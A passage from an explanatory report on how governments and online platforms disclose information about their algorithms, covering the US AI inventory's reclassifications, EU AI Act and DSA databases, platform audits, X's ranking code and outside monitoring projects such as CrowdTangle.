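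Of the 272 matched uses in the top classes in 2024, 228 became high-impact in 2025. The other 44, about one in six, left the top class and no longer had to answer those questions. Agencies moved 16 of them to a category for systems that are presumed to be high-impact but, in the agency's view, are not. This category requires a written reason. Agencies moved the remaining 28 to "not high-impact", which doesn't require a reason, and gave none for 18 of them.

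The written reasons were often uninformative. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the category that requires a reason, including some that were not among the 44. The sentence begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" and then repeats the official definition. Across all agencies, 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts.

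One of the Justice Department's 32 entries is for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records. The department described the service's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it classed the service as rights-impacting and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 it reclassified the service, so the question no longer applied and the form was complete without an answer.

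Some of the 44 may have been in the wrong class in 2024, and most systems in the top classes stayed there, so these changes do not prove that agencies switched categories to avoid questions. But even agencies within one department can classify the same system differently. PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact, while the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

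Even for high-impact systems in operation, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank in 44.9% of entries and reported having established training for the systems' operators in only 18.1%. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blank answers about impacts.

#### Answers that disappear

Each release replaces the one before it, so an answer can vanish even when the question stays the same. This happened to the Care Assessment Needs Score, which Veterans Affairs uses to estimate a patient's risk of hospital admission or death. The department had described its data in some detail in 2024:

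| Question | 2024 answer | 2025 answer |
|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | Medical conditions, laboratory results, medications, vital signs, social history and other patient data | Blank |
| Which demographic variables does it use? | Race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age, socioeconomic status | Blank |
| Does it involve personally identifiable information? | No | Blank |

A veteran could have learned from the 2024 release that race or ethnicity was among the score's inputs. The 2025 release no longer included that information, although nothing in the inventory indicates that the score had changed. The 2024 answers may not all have been right. The program was listed as involving no identifiable information, which is a little surprising because it used individual patients' medical records. But a reader could at least have questioned that answer, which is missing from the 2025 entry.

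Overall completion figures would have hidden that Veterans Affairs stopped answering the question about identifiable information altogether in the second year. Among 485 matched uses for which the question was required in both years, 102 gained an answer and 90 lost one, so the share with an answer rose from about 78% to 81%. The Justice Department supplied 100 of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 76 of the losses.

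Other answers were changed rather than left blank. In 2024, Homeland Security's entry for Hurricane Score listed both bias and false positives as sources of error, included country of origin among the demographic features, and described an established process for contesting an outcome. In 2025, the department listed only false positives, left out country of origin, and wrote that the law did not allow an appeal. It did not explain any of these changes.

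Das and colleagues point out that an answer about safeguards can disappear for four reasons: the budget office removed the question, the agency reclassified the system, the agency left the field blank, or the system changed. Only the last is a change in what the government does with AI, but the latest release would look the same in all four cases. A reader who cannot compare releases therefore learns little from the blank.

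The published file can also be out of date. After an April 2026 deadline, Veterans Affairs completed its risk management answers for most uses and moved the rest to categories that did not require them. In July, Homeland Security retired Hurricane Score and three other uses. Readers of the combined inventory could not tell whether a blank answer was awaiting an update or was no longer required because the agency had reclassified the system.

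Das and colleagues mostly recommend simple record-keeping. Each system would keep one identification number, and old answers would stay visible beside new ones. The inventory would distinguish a missing answer from one the agency was not required to give. An agency that moved a system into or out of the top category would have to explain why, and say whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed.

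### Germany's voluntary platforms

Germany has no federal register, but at least five platforms have published information about AI systems. Peljto and colleagues audited the two main ones against a checklist they drew from a 2025 proposal for a national register. They recorded whether each platform met each item fully, partly or not at all, or whether an outsider could not tell.

The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") covers public administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use, and by May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 others that agencies were planning or winding down. Participation is voluntary. Peljto and colleagues conclude that the platform mainly helps officials exchange information. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), lists 1,305 projects but focuses on research and industry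 rather than government.

Both platforms provide reasonably good basic descriptions but poor information about risk. Plattform Lernende Systeme publishes no risk classification or assessment. The Marktplatz gives a risk classification without further details. It also has fields for data protection impact assessments, which examine how a system could harm people through its use of their data. These fields were empty for every system the researchers analysed, and the platform did not explain why. Neither platform gives the public a way to report a problem with a particular entry.

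The audit is more useful for finding specific gaps than for scoring the platforms. Its charts give every item equal weight, so a missing agency logo counts as much as a missing assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The researchers couldn't see how the platforms check submissions internally, so they marked such items as inaccessible rather than assuming that the checks did not exist.

### Legal duties and exemptions

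In the summer of 2026, Das and Guha collected 1,507 records from the Dutch register, 133 from the British register and 3,611 from the US inventory. These counts can't be used to rank the governments by how much AI they use, because the registers cover different things. The Dutch register includes municipalities, and about 91% of its records describe systems in operation, whereas 44.6% of the US records describe systems still in development.

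The legal duties also differ. Peljto and colleagues describe the Dutch publication standard as voluntary. The UK made its standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but not for local councils. US federal agencies have had to compile inventories under the executive order and the law, but the requirement has not ensured good data. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

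A comparison with an outside list suggests how incomplete a government register can be. In Das and Guha's data, Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection that covers many European countries, had 135 records for the UK, almost the same number as the UK's own register. Das and Guha could confirm only six systems that appeared in both. For the Netherlands they confirmed nine, although the outside collection had 168 Dutch records. They probably missed some matches because the lists use different names and describe systems at different levels of detail, but neither list is close to complete.

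Registers leave out some information by design. In the US, other laws can override the reporting rules, and the Department of Labor withheld certain fields in some of its entries. The definition of AI that a register uses can also exclude some systems. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act list techniques that do not count as AI, including linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods of prediction. Simple scoring and eligibility programs can wrongly refuse people benefits, but Peljto and colleagues relay a concern that such programs could escape any register that adopts the Act's definition.

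### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also requires a public EU-wide database of high-risk AI systems. It would cover systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and could make registration compulsory in countries that now rely on voluntary lists. The database was not yet available when Peljto and colleagues carried out their audit in 2026.

That summer the EU changed the Act's timetable. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that on 16 June members voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products,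 such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, do not change the article that requires registration or the one that establishes the database. But the public is unlikely to see anything close to a complete list before the high-risk rules apply.

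The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduces the information that providers must register about some systems. A provider can decide that a system on the sensitive list is not high-risk because it poses no significant danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. The regulation keeps the duty to register these systems, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the provider can submit less information about them. The provider must also document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see.

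As in the American arrangement, the organisation disclosing the information also makes the classification that determines how much it discloses. The EU's version has a safeguard that the US inventory lacks, because an authority can demand the reasoning behind every classification. The public sees only the shortened entry, so it will depend on the authorities to ask.

The Act also keeps some of the most consequential systems out of public view. Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, providers and agencies must register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a restricted part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The US inventory, despite its blanks, is more open. It lists Customs and Border Protection's use of facial matching at airline check-in,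 whereas a comparable border control system in Europe would belong in the restricted part.

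## What do platforms' own reports show?

The AI Act's database is not yet open, but the EU already runs a far larger one for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts a user's post must explain why in a "statement of reasons". It must also send a copy, without personal data, to this public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Platforms also publish periodic summary reports with totals for removals, appeals and the use of automation. Both the statements and the summaries are self-reports, although the law sets much of their content.

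The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Many of them probably have little to do with news or politics. The most common violation category is a catch-all for breaches of a platform's own terms, followed by unsafe or prohibited products and infringements of consumer information rules. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, people can search individual statements for six months and download daily files for 18 months, while a dashboard shows totals for the last five years.

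### One removed video

In an entry in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), TikTok reported removing a video on 18 May 2026, the day it was posted. TikTok gave the ground as "Misinformation" and the category as "Negative effects on civic discourse or elections". It found the video on its own initiative with automated tools and described the removal decision as fully automated.

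The removal applied in all 27 EU countries, Norway and Liechtenstein. Such a wide scope is normal. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight large platforms and found that 99% of the decisions applied uniformly across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Outsiders could hardly have known this before the database existed.

But the entry omits what the video showed, which claim TikTok considered false, who posted the video and how many people had watched it. The explanation is a general paragraph about TikTok's policy. It lists hoaxes, misleading AI-generated content and harmful conspiracy theories as examples, without indicating which applied. The explanation in another TikTok entry, which reached the European Commission ten minutes earlier, begins with the same words.

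Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Commission says in its FAQ that the database does not contain the moderated content and that platforms must remove personal data. The person who posted the video should receive more information. In a complaint about TikTok, the German civil liberties group GFF argues that the statement sent to a user must clearly identify the restricted content and the facts behind the decision. The poster can compare that explanation with the video, but the public cannot. If TikTok's software had mistakenly removed an accurate video about polling hours, the public entry could have looked the same, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about whether the decision was right. The summary reports help a little because they include the outcomes of users' appeals.

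### Restrictions, not recommendations

Both channels cover what platforms restrict but reveal very little about what their ranking algorithms promote. The form in the European Commission's *API and Schema* lets a platform record that it removed, demoted, labelled or age-restricted a post, cut off payments, or suspended an account. It has no option for recording that the platform showed a post to more people. If TikTok began recommending one party's videos twice as often, it would not have to file a statement about the change.

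Demotion comes closest to ranking, but even that is hard to follow. Instagram's owner, Meta, had described demoting "borderline content" that might spread disinformation without breaking the rules. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) could not trace this practice in Instagram's statements or its moderation totals.

Users who want to know what their feeds are promoting this week will therefore find almost nothing in either channel. The DSA also requires platforms to publish ad libraries and give researchers access to data, which address other parts of the problem.

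### Comparing the two channels

Platforms laid out their summary reports in different ways until a common template took effect in July 2025. The first standardised reports covered the second half of that year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared those reports with the 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed for the same six months.

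The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. In principle, the two columns should match.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the summary report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
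| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube reported nearly 180 times as many actions in its summary report as in the statements it filed in the database. For advertisements, which YouTube reported separately, the two totals differed by less than 2%. X filed statements only about illegal content, so the database contained nothing about how X enforced its own rules.

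A platform's summary report is sometimes less complete than the statements it files. Snapchat filed about 1.76 million statements for actions that followed a notice of illegal content, but counted only 2,961 such actions in its report.

Trujillo and colleagues could not determine which source was more accurate. A mismatch may come from a mistake, a different way of counting or a different reading of the law. A match would not prove that the figures were right either, because an operator could leave the same actions out of both sources.

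#### Automation

According to the database's front page, 43% of decisions are fully automated, but this figure depends on how operators use the term. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, even though they described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports.

X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation. It also reported acting on practically all the content on the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Almost all the statements concerned "synthetic media", meaning AI-generated or manipulated content.

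The summary reports also contain measures of how well automated moderation works. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content but a recall of only 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, so by this figure YouTube's system missed nearly all of them, which the accuracy figure alone would not show. Both numbers can be true if only about 1% of the items broke the rules, since a system that flagged nothing would then be right about 99% of the time. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two recall figures are comparable.

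Platforms were supposed to break these measures down by all 24 official EU languages, which could show whether moderation worked worse in Maltese than in English. Only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven languages, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

#### Delays

The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally submitted theirs on the day they made the decision. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days of the six-month period, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X submitted nothing on 52 days and had a median delay of 30.9 days.

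Such delays matter for anything that people are supposed to check regularly for current information. During the first eight weeks of the period, X submitted statements on only four days, and only a handful on those days. A reader who looked at X's weekly count that summer could have thought X had little to report that week, when its statements were just late.

#### Earlier reports

Readers can also compare a platform's latest report with its previous ones. Sekwenz and colleagues found that the number of content removals Instagram reported fell 91%, from 76.3 million in its first DSA report to 6.8 million in its fourth. Instagram did not explain the fall. Fewer people may have broken the rules, or Instagram may have enforced them less or changed how it counted removals.

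The direction of a mismatch can also reverse. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, compared with 12.6 million in the database. In the next period, the report listed 18.5 million, compared with 23.7 million in the database. An adjustment based on the earlier gap would have made the later figures worse.

### 47 million users in the Netherlands

Readers can check some figures against facts that the operator does not control, such as a country's population. Large platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in each EU country. They should count each person once, even if she uses both a phone and a laptop, and leave out bots. YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people.

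The Netherlands has about 18 million residents. Businesses can count as users too, so Trujillo and colleagues added the country's 8.5 million active enterprises and its monthly average of 2 million foreign tourists. They then divided YouTube's figure by the total:

47 ÷ (18 + 8.5 + 2) = 1.65

YouTube reported 65% more users than the country's residents, businesses and tourists combined. In the same report, its parent company, Google, wrote that the number of users should generally not exceed the number of residents and active enterprises combined. That limit would be 26.5 million.

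Google complained that the Commission had not given precise instructions for the count. It also suggested that privacy protections can make it count a person more than once if they use several devices. Such double counting may explain part of the excess, but the published figures were for signed-in users, whom Google should find easier to recognise across devices.

The Dutch figure doesn't affect YouTube's legal status, because the strictest rules apply once a platform has 45 million users in the EU, and YouTube reported 479 million. But anyone who used the Dutch figure to calculate a rate such as removals per user would get a misleadingly low result. The check can also reveal only overcounts. If YouTube had reported 10 million Dutch users when it had 15 million, the ratio would have looked reasonable.

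### The European elections of 2024

The European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024 provide a test of whether the database changes when risks rise. In their EU risk assessments, platforms had described special election measures, such as closer monitoring, dedicated teams and automated tools. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms filed between March and October 2024.

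The researchers compared the number of statements and the delay between posting and moderation before and after the election, and found no meaningful change. On six of the eight platforms, the trend in the number of statements turned slightly more upward in the weeks after the election. The researchers also found no general wave of later action against posts from the election period.

LinkedIn was the exception. On 11 September it moderated an unusual number of comments as misinformation, using the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. Tessa and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a link to the European elections. The timing is less certain than they suggest. They date the comments to mid-July, but their reported delay of about 45 days would put the comments at the end of July. The category also does not identify a particular election.

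Several platforms' figures shifted on other dates. The researchers connect a change on 29 June with new EU sanctions on Belarus and one on 19 July with a worldwide computer outage. The evidence for these links is weak, because something newsworthy happens on most days. For example, 19 July was also the day after the Parliament elected the president of the European Commission.

Tessa and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the overall lack of change. The platforms may not have adjusted their moderation, either because they thought their usual practices were sufficient or because they chose not to. That would be hard to reconcile with their own risk assessments. Or they may have made changes that the database did not capture. Some preventive measures do not produce statements, platforms may have left out details, and the categories may be too broad to show a shift.

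Some evidence supports the second explanation. On average, the platforms assigned about 41% of their statements to a vague category called "scope of platform service", almost the same share as when the database opened. When TikTok suspended many accounts on 10 May, a month before the vote, its explanations were too general for the researchers to tell whether the suspensions were related to the election.

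In both cases, someone monitoring the election could not have used the database to distinguish a platform that was working hard to protect the vote from one that was doing nothing.

### Audits that platforms pay for

The DSA also requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains that the platforms commission and fund these audits, although the law bans conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform. She examined the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines, which showed significant discrepancies in how the companies carried out their transparency duties. She points out that platform auditors lack standards like those developed over decades for financial auditors.

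*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four audit reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while KPMG audited TikTok. One of the platforms' duties was to let users choose between the options a platform offers for recommending content.

EY wrote that it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that the settings had an influence, but it did not report how large that influence was. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the option. For TikTok, KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems, and so could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period.

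KPMG's statement does not show that TikTok's options failed. It may be the most informative of the four assessments because it discloses what the auditor did not know. Yet Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while the other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties. A reader who compared only the verdicts could wrongly conclude that TikTok performed worse, when the difference was that its auditor was more candid.

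Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. Their criticism also covers only the first round of reports. Still, a check at a single point in time is poorly suited to an algorithm that keeps learning and changing.

They recommend that auditors also test the algorithms with simulated users, as in sock-puppet audits. In an earlier study that they cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok offered explanations would have missed this.

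### X's ranking code

X has taken a different approach by publishing code for its ranking algorithm. The first release, in 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, showed how much weight the algorithm gave to different reactions to a post. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. The release left out important parameters, the trained model and the data. A former Twitter executive quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023) described publishing the code without the data as mostly "smoke and mirrors".

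X published a new version in January 2026. According to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the documentation that accompanies the code, a model based on xAI's Grok predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways. The system then combines these predictions into a score:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + ...

Some weights are negative. The code shows that blocking an author counts against a post but doesn't show by how much, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains.

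The same published formula can rank two posts in either order, depending on the missing weights. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 3%. If a reply counts as much as two likes, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.10, so A ranks higher. If a reply counts as much as 54 likes, the ratio in the 2023 release, A scores 0.64 and B scores 1.66, so B ranks higher.

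X also withheld the training data and, at first, the model. The computer scientist John Thickstun calls the release "redacted" and says that outsiders cannot use it for auditing or oversight, in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, likewise says that people could read the January code but not run it. An update on 15 May added a pipeline that people could run, but the released model was smaller than the one behind the real feed, and the numerical weights remained secret, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Researchers can experiment with this model but cannot assume that the results hold for X.

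Readers can still learn from the code, for example, where the feed's posts come from and that X filters out posts more than a day old. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk also promised to republish the code every four weeks with notes on what had changed. Regular releases would help people notice changes to the system's design. But X could alter what millions of people see by retraining the model on new data, without changing the code.

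The lack of a model also makes critics' claims about X harder to check. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that the model has learned to favour anger, and with it right-wing populists, because angry posts attract reactions. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the published code. The paired feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected are better evidence that X's ranking favours conservative posts, and comparing them did not require the code.

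### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Operators have reasons for not publishing everything. X said it left out the weights "for security reasons", presumably because people could use them to manipulate the feed. A spammer who knew that one reply was worth 54 likes would buy replies. People clearly want such knowledge. After the January release, Engadget found posts sharing tips for going viral, including one with more than 350,000 views, although Thickstun said that nobody could draw those conclusions from the code.

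This is a good argument for keeping exact weights secret, but a weaker one for withholding results. X could publish how often people see each party's posts in the ranked and chronological feeds without revealing how it calculates a score. This would be like the crash test that Diakopoulos prefers to engineering plans. Spammers might learn a little from very detailed results, but not much from weekly national totals. X published its weights in 2023, so it could strengthen its case by showing what abuse followed.

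Privacy is a more serious obstacle to releasing training data, which records what individual people liked, answered and blocked. The former executive who spoke to Fortune thought it impossible for Twitter to publish its training set. A public archive of removed videos could also expose private individuals and spread harmful material again. But platforms could add useful facts to a statement without creating these risks. For example, TikTok could have named the false claim in the video it removed and given a rough range for the number of views. Privacy also does not explain every refusal. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding from October 2025 that the two companies had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

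Platforms can reasonably claim a trained model as a trade secret, since a competitor could copy it at little cost. One solution is to let auditors inspect the model in confidence and publish only their conclusions. The public then has to trust the auditors, so the published report needs enough detail to justify that trust. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, but Solarova and colleagues found no accuracy figure or description of the method in the public report. Publishing an error rate would have let parents see how often YouTube treats a child as an adult, while giving competitors little useful information.

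## Can outsiders watch feeds and political ads day by day?

Platforms decide much of what goes into their own reports, so researchers and journalists have also tried to monitor feeds and political ads from outside. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's monthly dashboard comes closest to a public forecast. Other projects have paid or persuaded thousands of people to share what appears on their screens. Most of these projects depend on access that a platform can restrict or cut off.

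### A monthly reading for Canada

The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Canadian Situation Report Methodology* (2024) explains where the monthly figures come from. Researchers keep a list of politically influential people and organisations, and collect everything they post on six platforms, along with the number of likes, shares and comments. In May 2024 the list had 2,591 entries, which had produced about 394,000 posts in four weeks. A monthly survey of about 1,500 Canadians covers opinions and habits, such as whether they trust the media and avoid news.

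The network turns these data into scores, most of them between 0 and 1. Its inequality score is a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A score of 0 means every account gets equal engagement, and 1 means one account gets all of it. Other scores cover polarization, toxic speech, misinformation and foreign influence.

Bridgman, Parker and colleagues (2024) published the first edition, *Canadian Information Ecosystem Snapshot*, in May 2024. They found that five media organisations received about 65% of all engagement with news. They also observed very little foreign influence that month, although close to half of Canadians were concerned about misinformation and foreign influence. Reporting both lets readers compare the public's concern with the activity researchers detected.

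The scores can change for reasons unrelated to Canadian politics, such as researchers adding accounts to the list. If the list contains two accounts with equal engagement, the inequality score is 0. Adding two accounts with no engagement raises it to 0.5, even though nothing has changed online. The real list had grown to 5,515 entries by the time *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (Pehlivan, Park and colleagues, 2025) described the system. The network does not expect additions to change the overall picture radically, and it promises to point out months in which the list changed a lot.

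The dashboard also has no baseline, so a fall in one party's engagement on TikTok could mean that the ranking changed or that the party's videos were dull that month. The engagement figures include people outside Canada, because platforms do not break them down by country.

Daily readings would be difficult with the current sources. Pehlivan and colleagues designed the system to run about three days behind events, but they collect TikTok and Instagram posts only once a week. They use their own software to copy posts from public TikTok pages because TikTok's official research tool provides no data from Canada.

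#### Incidents

The network also declares "information incidents" when something unusual happens, then publishes updates and a final debrief. According to Canadian Digital Media Research Network slides from 2024, staff grade an incident by how far and how fast it has spread, how much effort it would take to contain, and what effects it has had. A slow-moving rumour in a small community on one platform ranks low, while one that spreads quickly to a national audience across all platforms ranks high.

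The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Canadian Digital Media Research Network* describes how more than 100 suspicious accounts on X posted similarly worded praise for Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre's rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, in August 2024. The network investigated and concluded that one amateur using poor AI-generated text was probably behind the campaign. The number of accounts alone would have made this look like a serious operation, so the follow-up told readers more than the initial alert.

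The observatory was still active in the autumn of 2026, when it published an update on fraud claims ahead of Alberta's 19 October referendum. It has merged into the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which is extending its work from social media to AI.

### Watching through volunteers' screens

A panel of volunteers can show what reaches people, not just what accounts publish, which is all that collecting public posts shows. The Markup (2020), an American news organisation, launched Citizen Browser in October 2020 with plans to pay a nationally representative panel of 1,200 people to install a special web browser on their desktop computers. The browser would record what Facebook and YouTube showed them.

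The Markup captured the Facebook feeds of a panel of paid participants daily. The panel grew larger than planned. According to The Living Library's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer*, 2,601 participants had contributed data by March 2021. The Markup also built a public dashboard, Split Screen, which compared what Facebook had shown to different groups over two weeks. Readers could see how feeds differed between people with different voting preferences, but not how much of the difference came from Facebook's algorithm, since those groups also have different friends and follow different pages.

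Citizen Browser was better at checking Facebook's promises. Facebook had said it would stop recommending political groups, but the panel's feeds showed that it was still doing so, according to Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*. This test needed no baseline, because a single recommendation was enough to contradict the promise. Facebook later changed its code, which temporarily made it harder for the project to collect data. Citizen Browser no longer runs. It collected feeds in 2020 and 2021, a period that included a German election, according to *Citizen Browser*, Waller's page about her work on the project.

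The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston is much larger. The Network Science Institute's *The National Internet Observatory welcomes its first external researchers* (2025) reports that the observatory had recruited more than 10,000 people since 2023 to install software on their phones and browsers. In an early study, its researchers repeated earlier work on whether Google showed liberals and conservatives different search results, and again found no partisan difference. The repeat took several weeks, compared with three years for the original, and had three times as many participants. The researchers also found that liberals and conservatives saw similar information on Reddit, but very different information on Facebook and X.

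The US National Science Foundation has given the project $15.7 million, according to the National Internet Observatory's *America's infrastructure for studying life online*. That is at most about $1,570 for each person recruited, although the money also pays for the software and secure systems that outside researchers use. The observatory was still running in May 2026, when it taught a class on its data at an academic conference. The National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026), the page for that class, says researchers could already apply for data on web searches and conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, but the social media data had not yet been released.

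This panel serves researchers more than the public. Researchers have to submit a proposal and wait for approval to use it, and everyone else has to wait for them to publish. But since it can repeat a three-year study in weeks, it could probably support a monthly public page if somebody paid for one.

Europe's main project relies on fact-checkers and researchers rather than a panel. The European Digital Media Observatory, based in Florence, had European Commission funding and 14 hubs at universities and research centres when The Logic's *New media research network at McGill, U of T launches* described it. Its regular briefs count articles by fact-checking organisations across Europe, sorted by subject. A rise in articles about migration could mean that more false claims about it are circulating or that fact-checkers have chosen to examine more of them.

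### CrowdTangle and the two top tens

For several years, outsiders could follow Facebook daily through CrowdTangle, which was founded in 2011 and showed which public posts were getting the most likes, comments and shares. The company, now called Meta, bought CrowdTangle in 2016 and made it free, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* describes it as perhaps the first major tool from a big social network that let the public analyse trends in real time.

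In 2020 Kevin Roose, a reporter at *The New York Times*, set up an automated Twitter account that used CrowdTangle to list the ten link posts from Facebook pages that got the most engagement each day. Gizmodo Australia reported that the list for 10 November 2020, a week after the US presidential election, had five posts from Donald Trump's page, two from the evangelist Franklin Graham and one from the conservative commentator Dan Bongino. People often cited the lists as evidence that Facebook's algorithm favoured the right.

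Facebook (2020) replied that engagement is different from reach, the number of people who see a post. Many people scroll past a post without reacting, and posts by pages were a minority of what people saw. The account "drove executives crazy" at Facebook, according to Nieman Lab, and they considered starting a rival account based on reach.

*Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) presented the first of Facebook's quarterly reports on what Americans see in their feeds, covering April to June 2021. Friends and family accounted for 57% of the posts people saw, while the most-viewed news sites accounted for only 0.31% of views. Engadget noted that Fox News, Newsmax, Bongino and the commentator Ben Shapiro regularly led lists ranked by engagement but did not appear in Facebook's lists.

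#### How both could be right

A small and enthusiastic audience can produce a great deal of engagement, while a recipe can reach many more people who barely react. There is also a third measure. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) points out that Facebook's rankings counted each viewer only once, however often that person saw links to a site. Invented figures for two websites over three months show how much this matters:

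| | Recipe site | Political site |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw its links | 10 million | 2 million |
| Times each person saw them | 1 | 20 |
| Total views | 10 million | 40 million |
| Likes, comments and shares | 50,000 | 1 million |

The recipe site ranks first by number of viewers, and the political site ranks first by views and by engagement. All of these rankings are accurate. The number of viewers measures how many Americans came across the political site, while views measure how much of people's feeds it filled. Without a baseline, none of these measures can show whether the algorithm favoured either site.

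#### The report Facebook held back

Two days after the first report appeared, *The New York Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared an earlier one, for January to March 2021, and decided not to publish it. Executives feared it would make the company look bad, according to internal emails described in *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, Qatar Tribune's reprint of the story.

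The most-viewed link in the unpublished report was a news story about a Florida doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nearly 54 million US users saw it, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). The story was factual and noted that investigators had found no link between the vaccine and the death, but several accounts that regularly raise doubts about vaccines shared it. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said the company wanted to make "key fixes to the system" before publishing the report, and admitted that it was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company". Facebook then released the report.

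The episode shows that when an operator can decide whether to publish each edition, readers of a reassuring report cannot be sure that a worrying one would have appeared, whatever the report measures.

#### The reports in 2026

Meta still produces the reports, but they now differ less from the old engagement lists. In the second quarter of 2026, the page with the most US viewers belonged to David J. Harris Jr., a conservative commentator, with 139.4 million. Fox News was second and Newsmax fourteenth, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Facebook's 2021 argument that the most widely seen content was mostly apolitical no longer fits its own figures. Readers cannot tell from the lists whether this is because Facebook changed its ranking or because those pages gained followers.

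Some of the totals are more informative than the lists. Posts with links to other websites made up just under 13% of views in the first report and 1.1% in the second quarter of 2026. If Meta counted the same way throughout, Facebook has almost stopped showing people links to outside sites, including news sites.

The lists cover a tiny part of what people see. The top 20 posts made up about 0.03% of US views, so the lists could miss any change in the rest. Some of the listed posts can't be viewed either. The fourth most widely seen post of the first quarter reached 32.5 million viewers, but the report has only a note that it is no longer available. Updates have also become less frequent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that from 2026 the company would release these reports twice a year, to match the schedule of its EU reports.

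#### The closure

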